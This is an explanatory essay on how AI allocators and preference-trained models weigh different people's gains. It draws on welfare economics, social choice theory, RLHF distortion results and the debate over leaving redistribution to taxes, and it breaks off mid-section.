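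Adding a user D to the priority appointment example shows how this affects the remedies so far. D has the same $20,000 as B and would gain just as much. D has been ill for years, clinics have repeatedly turned D away, and D now expects only a sixth of the real benefit. The weighted bids use an ε of 1, which is correct for these users. The last row assumes that each user has 100 credits to divide between clinic visits and leisure, would gain 0.01 from the leisure, and splits the credits in proportion to the gains they expect.

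| | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual gain from the appointment | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gain the user expects | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| WTP | $995 | $591 | $100 |
| Weighted bid | $398 | $1,182 | $200 |
| Credits spent on clinic visits | 50 | 75 | 33 |

D loses to A under every rule, although D would gain three times as much. Raising the weight does not solve this, because B and D have the same income and any formula that uses only income gives them the same weight. D's bid would need a weight of nearly 12 to count for as much as it should, and at that weight B's bid would count for six times too much.

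Equal budgets do correct the problem when someone's expectations have fallen by the same proportion for everything. If D had come to expect a sixth as much from leisure too, D would still spend 75 credits on clinic visits, because the ratio between the two expected gains would be the same as B's. Equal budgets fail when someone has given up on one particular thing, as people are likely to do after being refused it repeatedly.

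Happiness surveys have a similar weakness. Sen argues that someone who is poor, overworked and ill is not doing well, even if religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made them content. If the poorest people report more satisfaction than their lives warrant, surveys will tend to understate how much money matters to them, and therefore ε.

Sen would look instead at what people can do and be, such as whether they are well nourished. In one of his examples, the richer of two poor people eats more but is more undernourished, because of a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease. An income weight would favour the poorer person, even though the richer one is worse nourished.

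Robeyns, in *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, reviews evidence on how common adaptive preferences are, the term philosophers use for desires that people have shrunk to fit their circumstances. Tania Burchardt studied British people born in 1970 and found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education chose to do so. David Clark, writing about poorer countries, found only limited support for the idea. Serene Khader warns that outsiders can mistake a practical obstacle for a state of mind, misread a sensible trade-off, or fail to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture.

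These warnings also apply to D. A low bid might mean that D has lost hope, cannot get time off work, or has a mild condition. Robeyns thinks statistics can show that aspirations differ by class or gender, but that analysts can't always use them to clean the data. Somebody usually has to talk to the people concerned.

### Where consumers should decide

Daniel Acland makes a narrower proposal in *What's In, What's Out?*, which is to keep cost-benefit analysis but limit what goes into it. Under what economists call consumer sovereignty, people's own preferences determine what counts as a benefit to them. Measuring a benefit by someone's willingness to pay defers to their preferences in this way, so Acland would include only effects over which consumers ought to be sovereign. He does not think rights and fairness become consumer matters just because people are willing to pay for other people's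 rights or a fairer society.

Suppose 1,000 residents would each pay $50 to keep members of another religion out of a public park, and 20 members of that religion would each pay $500 to use it. Adding up these amounts favors exclusion, $50,000 to $10,000. If everyone had the same income, wealth weights would not change the result. Acland's rule leaves the residents' $50,000 out of the sum, because who may enter a public park is not for consumers to decide.

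Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein take nearly the opposite view in *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2017). They argue that people suffer a real loss of welfare when a policy compromises their moral values, that agencies are wrong to ignore this loss, and that private willingness to pay is the best measure of it. But they accept that the law puts some commitments beyond cost-benefit analysis, and that preventing such losses is not the main reason to protect moral values. The second concession supports Acland, because if the main reason to protect a right is something else, a total that includes only what bystanders would pay for it can mislead whoever relies on it.

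With Acland's test, a designer knows what to ask but must still work out the answer, which is often easier than it looks. For example, a clinic might let patients spend credits on a morning slot instead of an afternoon one, which is a matter of convenience, but decide by need who gets seen this week. Séb Krier draws a comparable line, for AI agents, between decisions to price and decisions to put to a vote.

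### Norms for a role

If bids do not decide who gets seen, a designer needs another rule. *Moral limits of what exactly* lists three alternatives to the market that Anderson discusses: professional standards, gift exchange and public goods. Professional standards are the closest to what Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) recommend for AI systems in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They reject the common assumption that a system serving many people should maximise the satisfaction of their combined preferences. They think it should follow norms suited to its role, as a self-driving car follows the rules of the road, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those norms.

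Preferences still count as evidence on this view. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the people who rate a chatbot's answers during training usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would enjoy it. The developer is already teaching the system a standard, even if they call it a preference.

Opinions also don't all have to count equally. Copyright holders might get a veto over the copying of their work, no matter how many users want to copy it. When people disagree about whether something is harmful, a designer might give more say to those it would affect most, or put all the weight on whoever objects most strongly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept some comparisons between people, such as giving one person's severe illness more weight than another's dislike of wearing a mask, but they deny that utility theory alone can justify such comparisons.

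The more demanding version of the proposal draws on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon and requires designers to be able to justify a norm to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on such norms more easily than on a scale for comparing everyone's preferences. It is also easier for a system to learn a few rules than to infer millions of desires.

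They do not discuss booking systems, but their approach is easy to apply to one. Suppose the appointment is at a clinic, and patients, staff and funders have agreed that the most urgent case goes first, that the longest wait breaks ties, and that nobody can pay to move up. The system asks about symptoms, and a nurse checks the answers. A's condition is routine, while B's and D's are equally urgent. B has waited two weeks and D six, so D gets the appointment. D's low expectations no longer matter, because the nurse asks what is wrong with D, not what D would give up for treatment. The clinic can tell A that the condition can safely wait, and A has reason to accept that because A may be an urgent case next year. If the appointment had gone to someone because they were richer, the clinic would find that harder to justify to B.

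Urgency bands are coarse, so a routine patient who would gain slightly more than an urgent one still has to wait. People may also not agree on a rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest working out what people would agree to if they bargained, letting them run separate systems where one person's system barely affects anyone else, and negotiating minimum standards for the rest. But separate systems don't help when there is only one appointment, and a designer who works out a hypothetical agreement may mostly be guessing. Robeyns adds that people who have learned to expect little may ask for little when they help write the rules, so D's problem can recur.

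### Trade-offs without bids

Critics of all these positions reply that resources are still scarce. In 1981 Steven Kelman argued that some safety and environmental rules are right even when their costs exceed their benefits, and he opposed putting dollar values on things that markets do not sell. Many readers objected, including DeLong in *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis*. The usual objection is that officials who refuse to name a price still have to choose, and that their choices imply an exchange rate nobody has examined.

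This is right about budgets. Suppose an agency funds a programme that prevents one death for every $10 million and turns down another that prevents one for every $1 million. Moving $10 million from the first to the second would prevent nine more deaths, whether or not the agency is willing to put a price on life. The clinic has the same problem, because "most urgent first" does not determine how many appointments to fund, and every extra one takes money from something else. The objection is strongest against Anderson's argument, because a budget forces officials to rank goods that people value in quite different ways, even if they do so by giving reasons instead of adding up sums.

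But the agency's mistake was found by comparing numbers of deaths, without asking what anyone would pay. Where officials do have to compare health with money, a legislature or a health service can debate how much to spend on a given improvement and apply the same limit to every patient. That limit is a kind of price, but whether patients fall within it doesn't depend on their wealth or their resignation to their circumstances. The need for trade-offs therefore doesn't answer Walzer or Sen, who object to letting individuals' wealth and hopes settle them.

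Some choices contain no hidden exchange rate. A country that gives each citizen one vote and forbids its sale is not rationing votes, so the ban does not conceal a price. Other choices imply only a range of prices. An agency that spends $10 million to prevent one death and declines to spend $50 million to prevent another has not committed itself to any particular figure in between, and it may have had different reasons each time.

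The clinic can answer the charge of concealment fairly easily by publishing its urgency bands and the waiting times in each. If routine patients wait six months so that urgent ones can be seen within a week, everyone can see that trade-off and argue about it.

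## Comparing gains between people, and how value learners do it

The appointment example started with gains of 0.01 for user A and 0.03 for user B, which no clinic could look up. Anyone who weights dollars by income has to assume that a unit on A's scale means the same as a unit on B's. People who prefer plain dollars, equal credits or a rule of urgency often hope to avoid that assumption. Supporters of the four views disagree first about whether anyone can justify such comparisons and whether anyone can avoid them.

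### What Robbins denied

In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Lionel Robbins (1932) accepted that an outsider can discover what one person prefers. If two economists disagree about which of two goods A would choose at certain prices, they can ask A or watch what A buys. Robbins argued that they have no such test for whether A gets more satisfaction from an income of £1,000 than B gets from twice as much. A and B might each claim to get more, a blood test would only measure their blood, and neither can look into the other's mind. Robbins concluded that people who compare satisfactions are relying on a convention, such as the democratic habit of treating people in similar circumstances as equally capable of enjoyment. He thought this convention might be good, but that economists could not verify it.

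Robbins explained where his doubt about comparing people's happiness came from in a 1938 comment, which a later collection reprints as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Robbins, 1997). He had read of an Indian official explaining utilitarianism to a high-caste Brahmin, who replied that it could not be right because he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable nearby. Robbins did not sympathize with the Brahmin but could think of no way to prove him wrong.

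Robbins nevertheless called the practical implications of the dispute "very slender". Colander, in *What Was "It" that Robbins Was Defining?*, explains that Robbins separated the science of economics, which should avoid value judgements, from political economy, which gives advice on policy and must include them. Designing an allocator is work of the second kind, so under Robbins's argument the designer may compare A with B but may not present the comparison as a measurement. Mongin (2018) argues that even this division is too sharp, because neither the ideal of value neutrality nor Hume's principle that no "ought" follows from an "is" supports separating economics from ethics so strictly.

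### How little unanimity can settle

A designer who refuses to compare gains between people can still use each person's ranking of the options. But in 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can turn people's rankings into one consistent social ranking while meeting four conditions. The conditions are that the rule works for any set of rankings, follows everyone's preference when all agree, ranks any two options using only people's rankings of those two, and doesn't let one person dictate the social ranking.

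Majority voting shows the difficulty. If Ann ranks three clinic plans X, Y, Z, Ben ranks them Y, Z, X, and Cal ranks them Z, X, Y, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that knowing how strongly each person feels does not help either if nobody can compare those strengths between people. Suppose Ann prefers X to Y by 10 points on her scale, and Ben prefers Y to X by 1 point on his. If the two scales have no common unit, we could just as well write Ann's 10 as 1 and Ben's 1 as 10, much as we can restate a temperature in Fahrenheit. A rule that does not depend on the choice of scale must give the same answer in both cases, so it can use only the direction of each preference, which brings back Arrow's problem.

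Without comparing people's gains, a designer can safely recommend little beyond changes that nobody opposes. Requiring unanimity doesn't settle whether A or B should get the appointment, because switching it from one to the other makes the person who loses it worse off.

Sen also found a way to compare gains with less than full comparability. Few people doubt that the Romans lost more from the burning of Rome than Nero gained, although nobody can measure their losses and his gain on an exact common scale. Rough limits on the exchange rate between people's units are often enough. If a clinic is sure only that one of B's units is worth between half and twice one of A's, B's gain of 0.03 counts for at least 0.015 of A's units. That is more than A's gain of 0.01, so B should have the appointment.

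### Harsanyi's case for comparing

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi offered the best-known argument for adding up utilities. He considered a planner who ranks risky prospects for a group. Suppose the planner and every member of the group judge a prospect by its expected utility, meaning the utility of each possible result multiplied by its probability. Suppose also that the planner is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. Harsanyi proved that the planner must then rank prospects by a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

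W = Σ aᵢuᵢ.

A small example shows why the planner must add up people's gains. One prospect is a coin toss that gives either Ann or Ben a gain of 1. Another gives each of them 0.5 for certain. Each person's expected gain is 0.5 either way, so both are indifferent and the planner must be too. The planner values the coin toss at the average of "Ann gains 1" and "Ben gains 1", and so must value the equal division at that same average, with no bonus for equality.

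The philosophical objections concern the assumptions. Peter Diamond pointed out in 1967 that, under them, a planner who is indifferent between giving a treatment to A and giving it to B must also be indifferent to deciding by coin toss, although most people think the coin toss is fairer. Sen objected that utilities which describe how people choose between gambles may not measure how well off they are. For example, a cautious person and a bold one could choose different gambles but enjoy the same life equally.

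The theorem also leaves the weights aᵢ open, so the planner needs an exchange rate between people that the theorem doesn't provide. To set it, Harsanyi asked what someone would choose if they had an equal chance of becoming each member of society, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. He thought such a person would maximise average utility. This exercise requires judging how good it would be to live as someone else, with their tastes. Harsanyi defended these judgements as ordinary, fallible inferences. He saw no scientific merit in assuming a hidden difference in what two people feel if they have similar bodies, upbringings and reactions.

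Pigou (1951), in *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics*, gave a more cautious version. He would assume that representative groups, such as the citizens of Birmingham and those of Leeds, get the same satisfaction from the same goods unless there was a special reason to think otherwise, but he would not assume this of any two individuals. This seems about right. Robbins's standard of proof would also prevent anyone from knowing that another person's broken leg hurts more than their own stubbed toe. But the inference is much safer for averages than for individuals, so it supports an income weight for a large population better than it supports a judgment about A and B alone.

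### The comparison inside a dollar total

An unweighted dollar total avoids comparing gains between people only if the gainers actually pay the losers. An allocator that moves the appointment from B to A without compensating B has in effect ranked A's gain above B's larger loss.

When the dollar total determines who gets the appointment, the system acts exactly as it would if the operator had chosen an exchange rate of five to one, even if the operator has no opinion about A's and B's minds. A defender can reply that the dollar figures describe only what people would pay, and that nobody has claimed A's gain is larger. That would be a fair description of figures in a report that someone else will read before deciding, but here the system acts on the total directly.

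### Dropping money leaves a scale to choose

A value learner might avoid using dollars by inferring how much each person values the options. Suppose it has done this for two people and three options, measuring each person's values on a separate scale.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

Before adding the rows, the designer has to decide how much one of person 2's points is worth in person 1's points. Option X totals 1, and Y totals 0.1 plus the value of person 2's single point. Y wins if that value is more than 0.9, and X wins if it is less.

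Designers usually settle this with a normalisation rule, which makes some feature of everyone's scale equal. One rule rescales each person's values to run from 0 to 1. Another makes each person's values sum to 1. A third gives each person's list of values the same length, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared values. The table gives totals in person 1's points.

| Rule | Worth of one of person 2's points | X | Y | Z | Chosen |
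|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of 0 to 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.90 | Y |
| Sum of 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.52 | X |
| Equal length | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.67 | X |

All three rules make interpersonal comparisons, though they sound neutral. With a range of 0 to 1, the designer assumes that the gap between the best and worst options matters equally to everyone, even if the choice is a matter of life and death for one person and mild convenience for another. With a sum of 1, person 2 loses influence because they like two options instead of one. Equal budgets work similarly. Adding up willingness to pay also makes an interpersonal comparison, because it treats an extra dollar as equally valuable to everyone.

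Another weakness of the range rule is that adding an option nobody would choose can change which option wins. Suppose we add W, which person 1 values at 0 and person 2 at −1. Person 2's values now run from −1 to 1, so the rule halves them to fit the range, and one of person 2's points is worth only 0.5 of person 1's. Y's score falls to 0.6 in person 1's points, while X, measured from the same starting point, keeps its score of 1. X now wins, although neither person has changed how they value X or Y. Arrow's third condition rules out this kind of change, which lets whoever draws up the list of options affect the result by adding bad ones.

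Normalisation can still be useful. In the example, a designer who is confident that person 2's point is worth at least as much as person 1's can choose Y without knowing the exact rate. But that confidence has to come from evidence about the two people, because the rules give different results and the values alone don't justify preferring one rule.

### How a preference-trained model fixes its scale

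Chatbot developers usually show people two responses and ask which is better, rather than asking for numbers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses these choices to fit a reward model that scores responses, then trains the chatbot to produce responses that score highly.

The reward model usually rests on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If person i gets utility uᵢ(x) from response x and uᵢ(y) from response y, the probability that they choose x is

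P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)))).

The probability is one half when the utilities are equal and approaches 1 as the gap between them grows. β measures how reliably choices follow utility. With β at 5, a person chooses the better response 62 percent of the time if the gap is 0.1, and 99 percent if it is 1.

Reversing the formula shows where the scale comes from:

β(uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)) = ln(P / (1 − P)).

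If one person answers the same question many times, how often they give each answer shows how large a difference they see between the options. This difference is measured in units of the person's unpredictability, so the more consistent their answers, the larger it must be.

This is an ingenious way to infer strength of preference from yes-or-no answers, but it implicitly compares strengths of preference between people. Suppose Ann and Ben both have a utility gap of 0.2 between two responses. Ann reads carefully and has a β of 5, so she picks the better response 73 percent of the time. Ben is in a hurry and has a β of 2.5, so he picks it 62 percent of the time. A developer who assumes they have the same β will conclude that Ann cares twice as much as Ben. Robbins would have recognised the problem, because no number of further choices between these responses could show whether Ben cares less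 or is less careful.

The choices also measure desire, which may differ from satisfaction. Pigou, following Henry Sidgwick, warned that people may want things that turn out to disappoint them. A reward model has the same limitation. A person who has learned to expect little can also mislead it, as user D misled the clinic.

### One reward model for many people

The formula describes one person, but developers commonly fit a single reward model to everyone's choices. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the result in *Distortion of AI Alignment* as the utility of a "mythical user", the imaginary person whose choices would best match the pooled data.

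Suppose a chatbot can answer a question about a medicine briefly or at length. Six users in ten slightly prefer the brief answer, with a utility gap of 0.1. The other four take several medicines and need the longer answer, with a gap of 1. On average, the longer answer is better by 0.34. The next table shows how the pooled data change as people choose more reliably.

| β | Majority choosing brief | Minority choosing brief | All users choosing brief | Higher score |
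|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 27% | 42% | Long |
| 5 | 62% | 1% | 38% | Long |
| 10 | 73% | under 1% | 44% | Long |
| 20 | 88% | under 1% | 53% | Brief |
| 50 | 99% | under 1% | 60% | Brief |

Suppose a majority mildly prefers a brief answer and a minority strongly prefers a long one. When people choose somewhat erratically, the majority often picks the long answer by accident while the minority hardly ever picks the brief one, so the totals reflect the strength of the minority's preference. When everyone chooses reliably, each choice counts as one vote and the majority wins. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, make the general point that fully consistent choices no longer show how intense a preference is. Fewer labelling mistakes can therefore make the pooled model worse at finding the answer that does the most good.

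It would help to ask each person many questions and record which answers came from the same person. Pooled data with one answer per person cannot show whether everyone leans slightly towards the brief answer or 60 percent always want it and 40 percent never do.

### Bounds on the loss

Gölz and colleagues measure how much average utility a training method can lose in this way. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means the method might achieve only half the best achievable average utility. They assume that every person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 on a shared scale and that everyone has the same β. Their results therefore show how much average utility can be lost by learning from comparisons between responses, even if comparisons between people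 make sense.

They first prove that some loss is unavoidable. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible responses. The proof uses a population like the following. With β at 5, about 9 percent of users get a utility of 1 from one special response and nothing from any other. The remaining 91 percent get 0.04 from every response except the special one, which gives them nothing. These proportions balance exactly, so every response beats every other half the time. The data look like coin tosses, and no method can find the special response except by luck. Yet its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other.

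Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture would beat in head-to-head comparisons, rather than giving responses scores. RLHF has a weaker guarantee. The next table applies when the developer sets no limit on how far training can move the model from its starting point.

| β | Lowest possible distortion, reached by NLHF | Upper limit for RLHF |
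|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large β, RLHF's worst case is at least about β, or twice as bad as NLHF's.

In practice, developers limit how far training can move a model so that it keeps its general abilities. NLHF's guarantee still holds under this limit, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues build an example with three responses, a, b and c. Nearly everyone gets a utility of 1 from c, a little from a and none from b, while a tiny minority wants only b. Most of the comparisons involve c, which nearly always wins, but the minority's few votes can make b beat c slightly more often than a does, so the reward model scores b above a. If the starting model hardly ever produces c, the limit prevents training from making c much more likely. The choice is then effectively between a and b, and the chatbot ends up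 producing b. With β at 10, a minority of one user in 5,000 is enough to cause this, and b's average utility is then about 1/500 of a's.

These figures are worst cases, and losses in real populations may be much smaller. Brodkey and colleagues took people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison for each person, and checked the results against other ratings. NLHF's distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.28, and their own method reduced it to 1.08. A test with four coffees is limited, but the result suggests losses of perhaps a fifth rather than four-fifths.

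Their method gives different groups different responses, using what an account already reveals, such as a user's custom instructions. It matches the best possible distortion bound for every group the designer names in advance, even if the groups overlap, and does much better than the bound when a group's members mostly share a favourite. The groups could be income bands. Each group's result is a ratio to the best that a single fixed mixture of responses could do for that group, so nobody has to decide whether the rich or the poor gain more. The method relies on a chatbot being able to answer two people differently, so it does not help an allocator with one appointment, who must turn one group away to serve the other.

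### Setting the weights openly

Several papers from 2026 make the weights visible to the designer. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) translate training rules into their effects on each person's welfare. They describe a person's preferences as a list of weights on features of the options, such as years of life gained and years spent waiting for a system that allocates kidneys. A second list, the trained system's impact, records how much more of each feature the system delivers than random choice would. Multiplying the matching items in the two lists and adding the products gives that person's welfare. The designer chooses how much each person's welfare counts in a weighted sum, with Harsanyi's theorem as the justification for using one.

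The translation shows that RLHF makes a comparison between people's gains that nobody chose. If the training questions match those the system later receives, ordinary pooled RLHF has the same average effect on everyone as drawing one labeller at random for each question and following their answer. A group that supplies 80 percent of the labels gets 80 percent of the draws, so whoever recruits the labellers sets the weights.

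Wojtowicz and colleagues computed these effects for 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses in the Community Alignment dataset. Some were worse off than under random choice, both with RLHF and with a system that maximised total welfare. A designer can prevent this by setting a floor under each person's welfare. Mathematically, the floor gives extra weight to whoever would otherwise fall below it. This is similar to a distributional weight, but it depends on how the system treats people instead of on their incomes. The floor lowers average welfare, and in this dataset a few hard-to-satisfy people caused most of the reduction.

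The welfare figures still depend on the Bradley-Terry formula. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimate each person's preferences from their own choices, so someone who answers more predictably tends to get larger weights on every feature, and therefore more influence over the total. The designer's explicit weights for each person multiply this implicit weighting.

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare the overall results of different policies for allocating donor hearts, such as more years of life gained against fewer deaths on the waiting list. From about 40 answers per person, they estimated the weight each person put on six goals. To combine the weights, they scale each person's set to the same overall magnitude and take the average, so nobody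 counts for more by answering more firmly. They note that any such average requires a common normalisation.

The choice of normalisation matters here too. Suppose one person cares only about years of life and another cares equally about years of life and fairness to disadvantaged patients. If each person's weights sum to 1, the average puts three times as much weight on years of life as on fairness. If each person's weights are instead scaled to the same Euclidean length, the ratio falls to about 2.4, because this scaling increases the second person's weights relative to the first's.

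On average, participants gave 37 percent of the weight to years of life gained, 28 percent to survival on the waiting list, and 9 percent to transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities. In a simulation, a policy trained on these weights still raised the transplant rate for those patients from 58.8 to 66.2 percent, because it improved on the current American policy in nearly every respect. However, the weights came from 26 members of academic communities, and equal length gave an equal say only to them.

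Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, set weights earlier, when deciding whose feedback to collect. Human labels are expensive, so they use a language model to guess most people's answers and spend a limited budget on collecting real ones. They direct each question to where it would add most to a welfare total. The designer can give a chosen group extra weight and also favour people whose answers the model guesses badly. In one of their settings, a small improvement for someone whose labels score 0.77 for accuracy counts about 1.6 times as much as the same improvement for someone at 0.87.

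When the designer doubled the weight of the chosen group, a tenth of the population, and did not favour people the model guessed badly, the group received over a third of the questions. Its labels became 9 to 10 percentage points more accurate, while average accuracy fell. With real labels for 20 percent of comparisons, a setting that favoured both the group and people the model guessed badly achieved 75 to 86 percent of the average improvement that real labels for all comparisons would have brought.

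The priorities had much less effect on the finished model. In two of the datasets, changing them made a difference of at most 0.13 percentage points to any measure of how well the trained model predicted people's preferences. Most of the results come from synthetic personas, and the favoured group was a random tenth of them. The method could favour poor users, but this experiment is weak evidence that doing so would change what they get.

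### Whether wealth returns through the feedback

The lottery over labellers shows how training on preferences could weight people by wealth, even though a reward model contains no prices. Suppose the richest fifth of a population uses a chatbot three times as often as everyone else, and the developer trains it on ratings that people give as they use it. The richest fifth then supplies 43 percent of the ratings. If the developer also counts ratings from paying subscribers twice, and only the richest fifth subscribes, its share rises to 60 percent. On any question where the two groups disagree completely, the trained model will give the richer group's preferred answer about 60 percent of the time. If the developer then trains the model always to give the highest-scoring answer, it will give the richer group's preferred answer to those questions every time.

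Nobody in this example bids or states an income. The example depends on whose feedback the developers of real systems collect, whether they give paying users more weight, and how much AI use rises with income.

Developers get some of their feedback from hired workers rather than customers, and these workers may be far from rich. OpenAI, for example, hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. But paid labellers also follow written instructions, so a company could use those instructions to favour its best customers even if none of the labellers resembled them. Feedback from hired labellers could therefore be skewed either towards or away from the preferences of richer people.

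AI use seems to be higher in richer countries. Anthropic reported in 2025 that these countries used its Claude models more per head. But this does not show how use varies between rich and poor people within a country, or how much of their use ends up in training data.

The research on distortion does not fill these gaps. Gölz and colleagues, Brodkey and colleagues, and Wojtowicz and colleagues study how labels turn into outcomes, and did not set out to measure whether a labeller's income affects their influence. Their results are not evidence that preference-trained models favour the rich, because the minority with strong feelings that a pooled model overlooks could be rich or poor.

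Differences in free time are another possible source of unequal weighting. Zilberstein and colleagues needed about 40 answers from each participant and removed those who did not finish, most of whom stopped after about eight. If people with long working hours drop out of such studies more often, the average will underrepresent them. People with more time might also answer more consistently, and the Bradley-Terry formula would then assign them stronger preferences. Both effects are plausible, but neither follows from the formula alone, and a researcher would have to compare answers with incomes or working hours to test for them.

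A developer could correct for heavy use by weighting ratings so that every user has the same total weight. This requires knowing which ratings came from the same person. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a developer who keeps individual records can choose any set of weights later, whereas one who pools the ratings anonymously cannot change the weights already in the pool. Keeping such records reduces users' privacy, but a company that already links ratings to accounts could test the effect of reweighting now. It could train one model on raw ratings and another on ratings weighted equally by person, then check whether the answers that subscribers prefer are less common in the second.

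## Whether redistribution should be left to taxes

Suppose the designer of the booking system could compare gains perfectly, and knew that user B, with $20,000, would gain three times as much from the priority appointment as user A, with $100,000. Many economists would still advise giving it to A, who would pay more for it. They agree that a dollar does more for B, but think governments should act on that through taxes and benefits, which can help poor people more cheaply than a rule about appointments. A proof supports counting every dollar equally here, and most of the disagreement is about the proof's assumptions.

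### Replacing a rule with a tax change

The economists who proposed selling chances of indivisible goods published the first version of the proof in the same year. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *Distributional Objectives Should Affect Taxes but Not Program Choice or Design*, consider a government choosing between programmes whose benefits depend on people's incomes. Write z for a person's income, T(z) for the tax they would pay if there were no programme, and b(z) for what the programme is worth to them in money. The government introduces the programme and raises the tax to T(z) + b(z). The person is then left with

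z − [T(z) + b(z)] + b(z) = z − T(z),

which is what they would have had without the programme. This is true at every income, so nobody has a new reason to work more or less, and the government has collected the programme's whole benefit as revenue. It could do the same with any other programme, so it should choose the one with the largest net benefit. If a programme that mostly helps the rich is worth $100 million after costs and one that mostly helps the poor is worth $80 million, the government can choose the first, use taxes to copy the second's pattern of benefits, and have $20 million left over.

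Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*, argue that redistribution discourages work however a government does it. They are answering the objection that legal rules might usefully do some of the redistribution because high taxes discourage work. Someone who loses 30 cents of each extra dollar to income tax and 1 cent to a rule that charges the rich more has the same reason to work as someone who loses 31 cents to income tax. But the rule also wastes resources in the activity it regulates.

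Their example is accident law. Under an efficient rule, accidents and precautions cost each person $1,000 a year. A second rule sets higher damages for rich people who cause accidents and lower damages for poor people who do. The rich then take too much care and the poor too little, and the average cost rises to $1,250. The table compares this second rule with the efficient rule and a slightly steeper income tax. Negative numbers are payments from the government.

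| Income | Tax with the pro-poor rule | Accident costs | Total | New tax with the efficient rule | Accident costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | −$2,000 | $500 | −$1,500 | −$2,500 | $1,000 | −$1,500 |
| $50,000 | $8,000 | $1,250 | $9,250 | $8,250 | $1,000 | $9,250 |
| $100,000 | $18,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 | $19,000 | $1,000 | $20,000 |

Each person ends up with the same total, and the same reward for earning more, as under the pro-poor rule. If incomes are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000, the government collects $8,250 per person instead of $8,000. The extra $250 is what the pro-poor rule wasted, and the government can give it back to everyone.

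Kaplow and Shavell also rank the tools for redistribution, with income tax first. A tax on a luxury such as yachts comes second, because it has the effects of an income tax and also pushes rich people towards other hobbies. A legal rule that overcharges yacht owners for accidents comes last, because it has the same effects as the yacht tax and also makes the owners spend too much on avoiding accidents.

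### What the proof assumes

The replacement works only under certain conditions:

- The government changes taxes when it changes the rule. Hylland and Zeckhauser describe this as society making "one grand decision".
- The rule affects everyone with the same income equally, so a tax based on income can reverse its effects.
- People respond to what the rule takes from an extra dollar of earnings as they would to a tax.
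- The tax authority sees incomes accurately.
- Nobody moves into or out of the country.
- The rule does not make leisure more or less attractive.

The second condition fails for most things an allocator hands out. Suppose 1,000 people have B's income and 100 of them need an appointment. A switch to ranking by willingness to pay costs those 100 people about $600 each, or $60,000 in total. If the government spends $60,000 by giving $60 to everyone at that income, the people who needed appointments are still $540 short, because most of the money goes to the 900 who lost nothing. To cover the full losses through the tax schedule, it would have to give all 1,000 people $600, at a total cost of $600,000.

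Hylland and Zeckhauser say that a government that values equality should then accept a smaller total benefit if it is spread more evenly within each income group. Liscow (2014), in *Reducing Inequality on the Cheap*, likewise argues that legal rules should sometimes consider characteristics other than income that a tax system handles poorly. Illness is a good example because, although governments pay sickness benefits, tax offices have no record of who lost a place in a booking system.

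In a later reply to critics, Kaplow and Shavell accepted that changing legal rules could sometimes help the income tax redistribute, though only very indirectly. *When Should the Legal System Help Redistribute Income?* lists other exceptions, including tax evasion and rules whose effect on earnings people barely notice. The last exception matters for allocators, since few people would turn down overtime because a booking system might then rank them lower. A rule that favours poor users may therefore discourage work less than a tax that moves the same amount of money.

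### The cost of moving a dollar

Hendren (2020), in *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights*, uses the Kaldor-Hicks framework to challenge the unweighted total. If the gainers have to compensate the losers through the tax system, whether they can afford to depends on the cost of operating taxes and benefits, including their effect on work. Hendren estimates that cost at each income and uses it to weight gains and losses at that income.

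The weight is what the government would have to spend to make people at a given income $1 better off:

g(y) = 1 + FE(y).

The 1 is the dollar given. FE(y), the fiscal externality, is the revenue the government loses because people change how much they earn in response, and it is negative if revenue rises. When the government cuts tax rates for top earners, they tend to report more income and pay tax on it, so a $1 tax cut costs only about $0.65. For low earners, the government can expand the earned income tax credit, an American wage subsidy. Some people adjust their earnings to get more of the credit, so $1 of help costs about $1.15.

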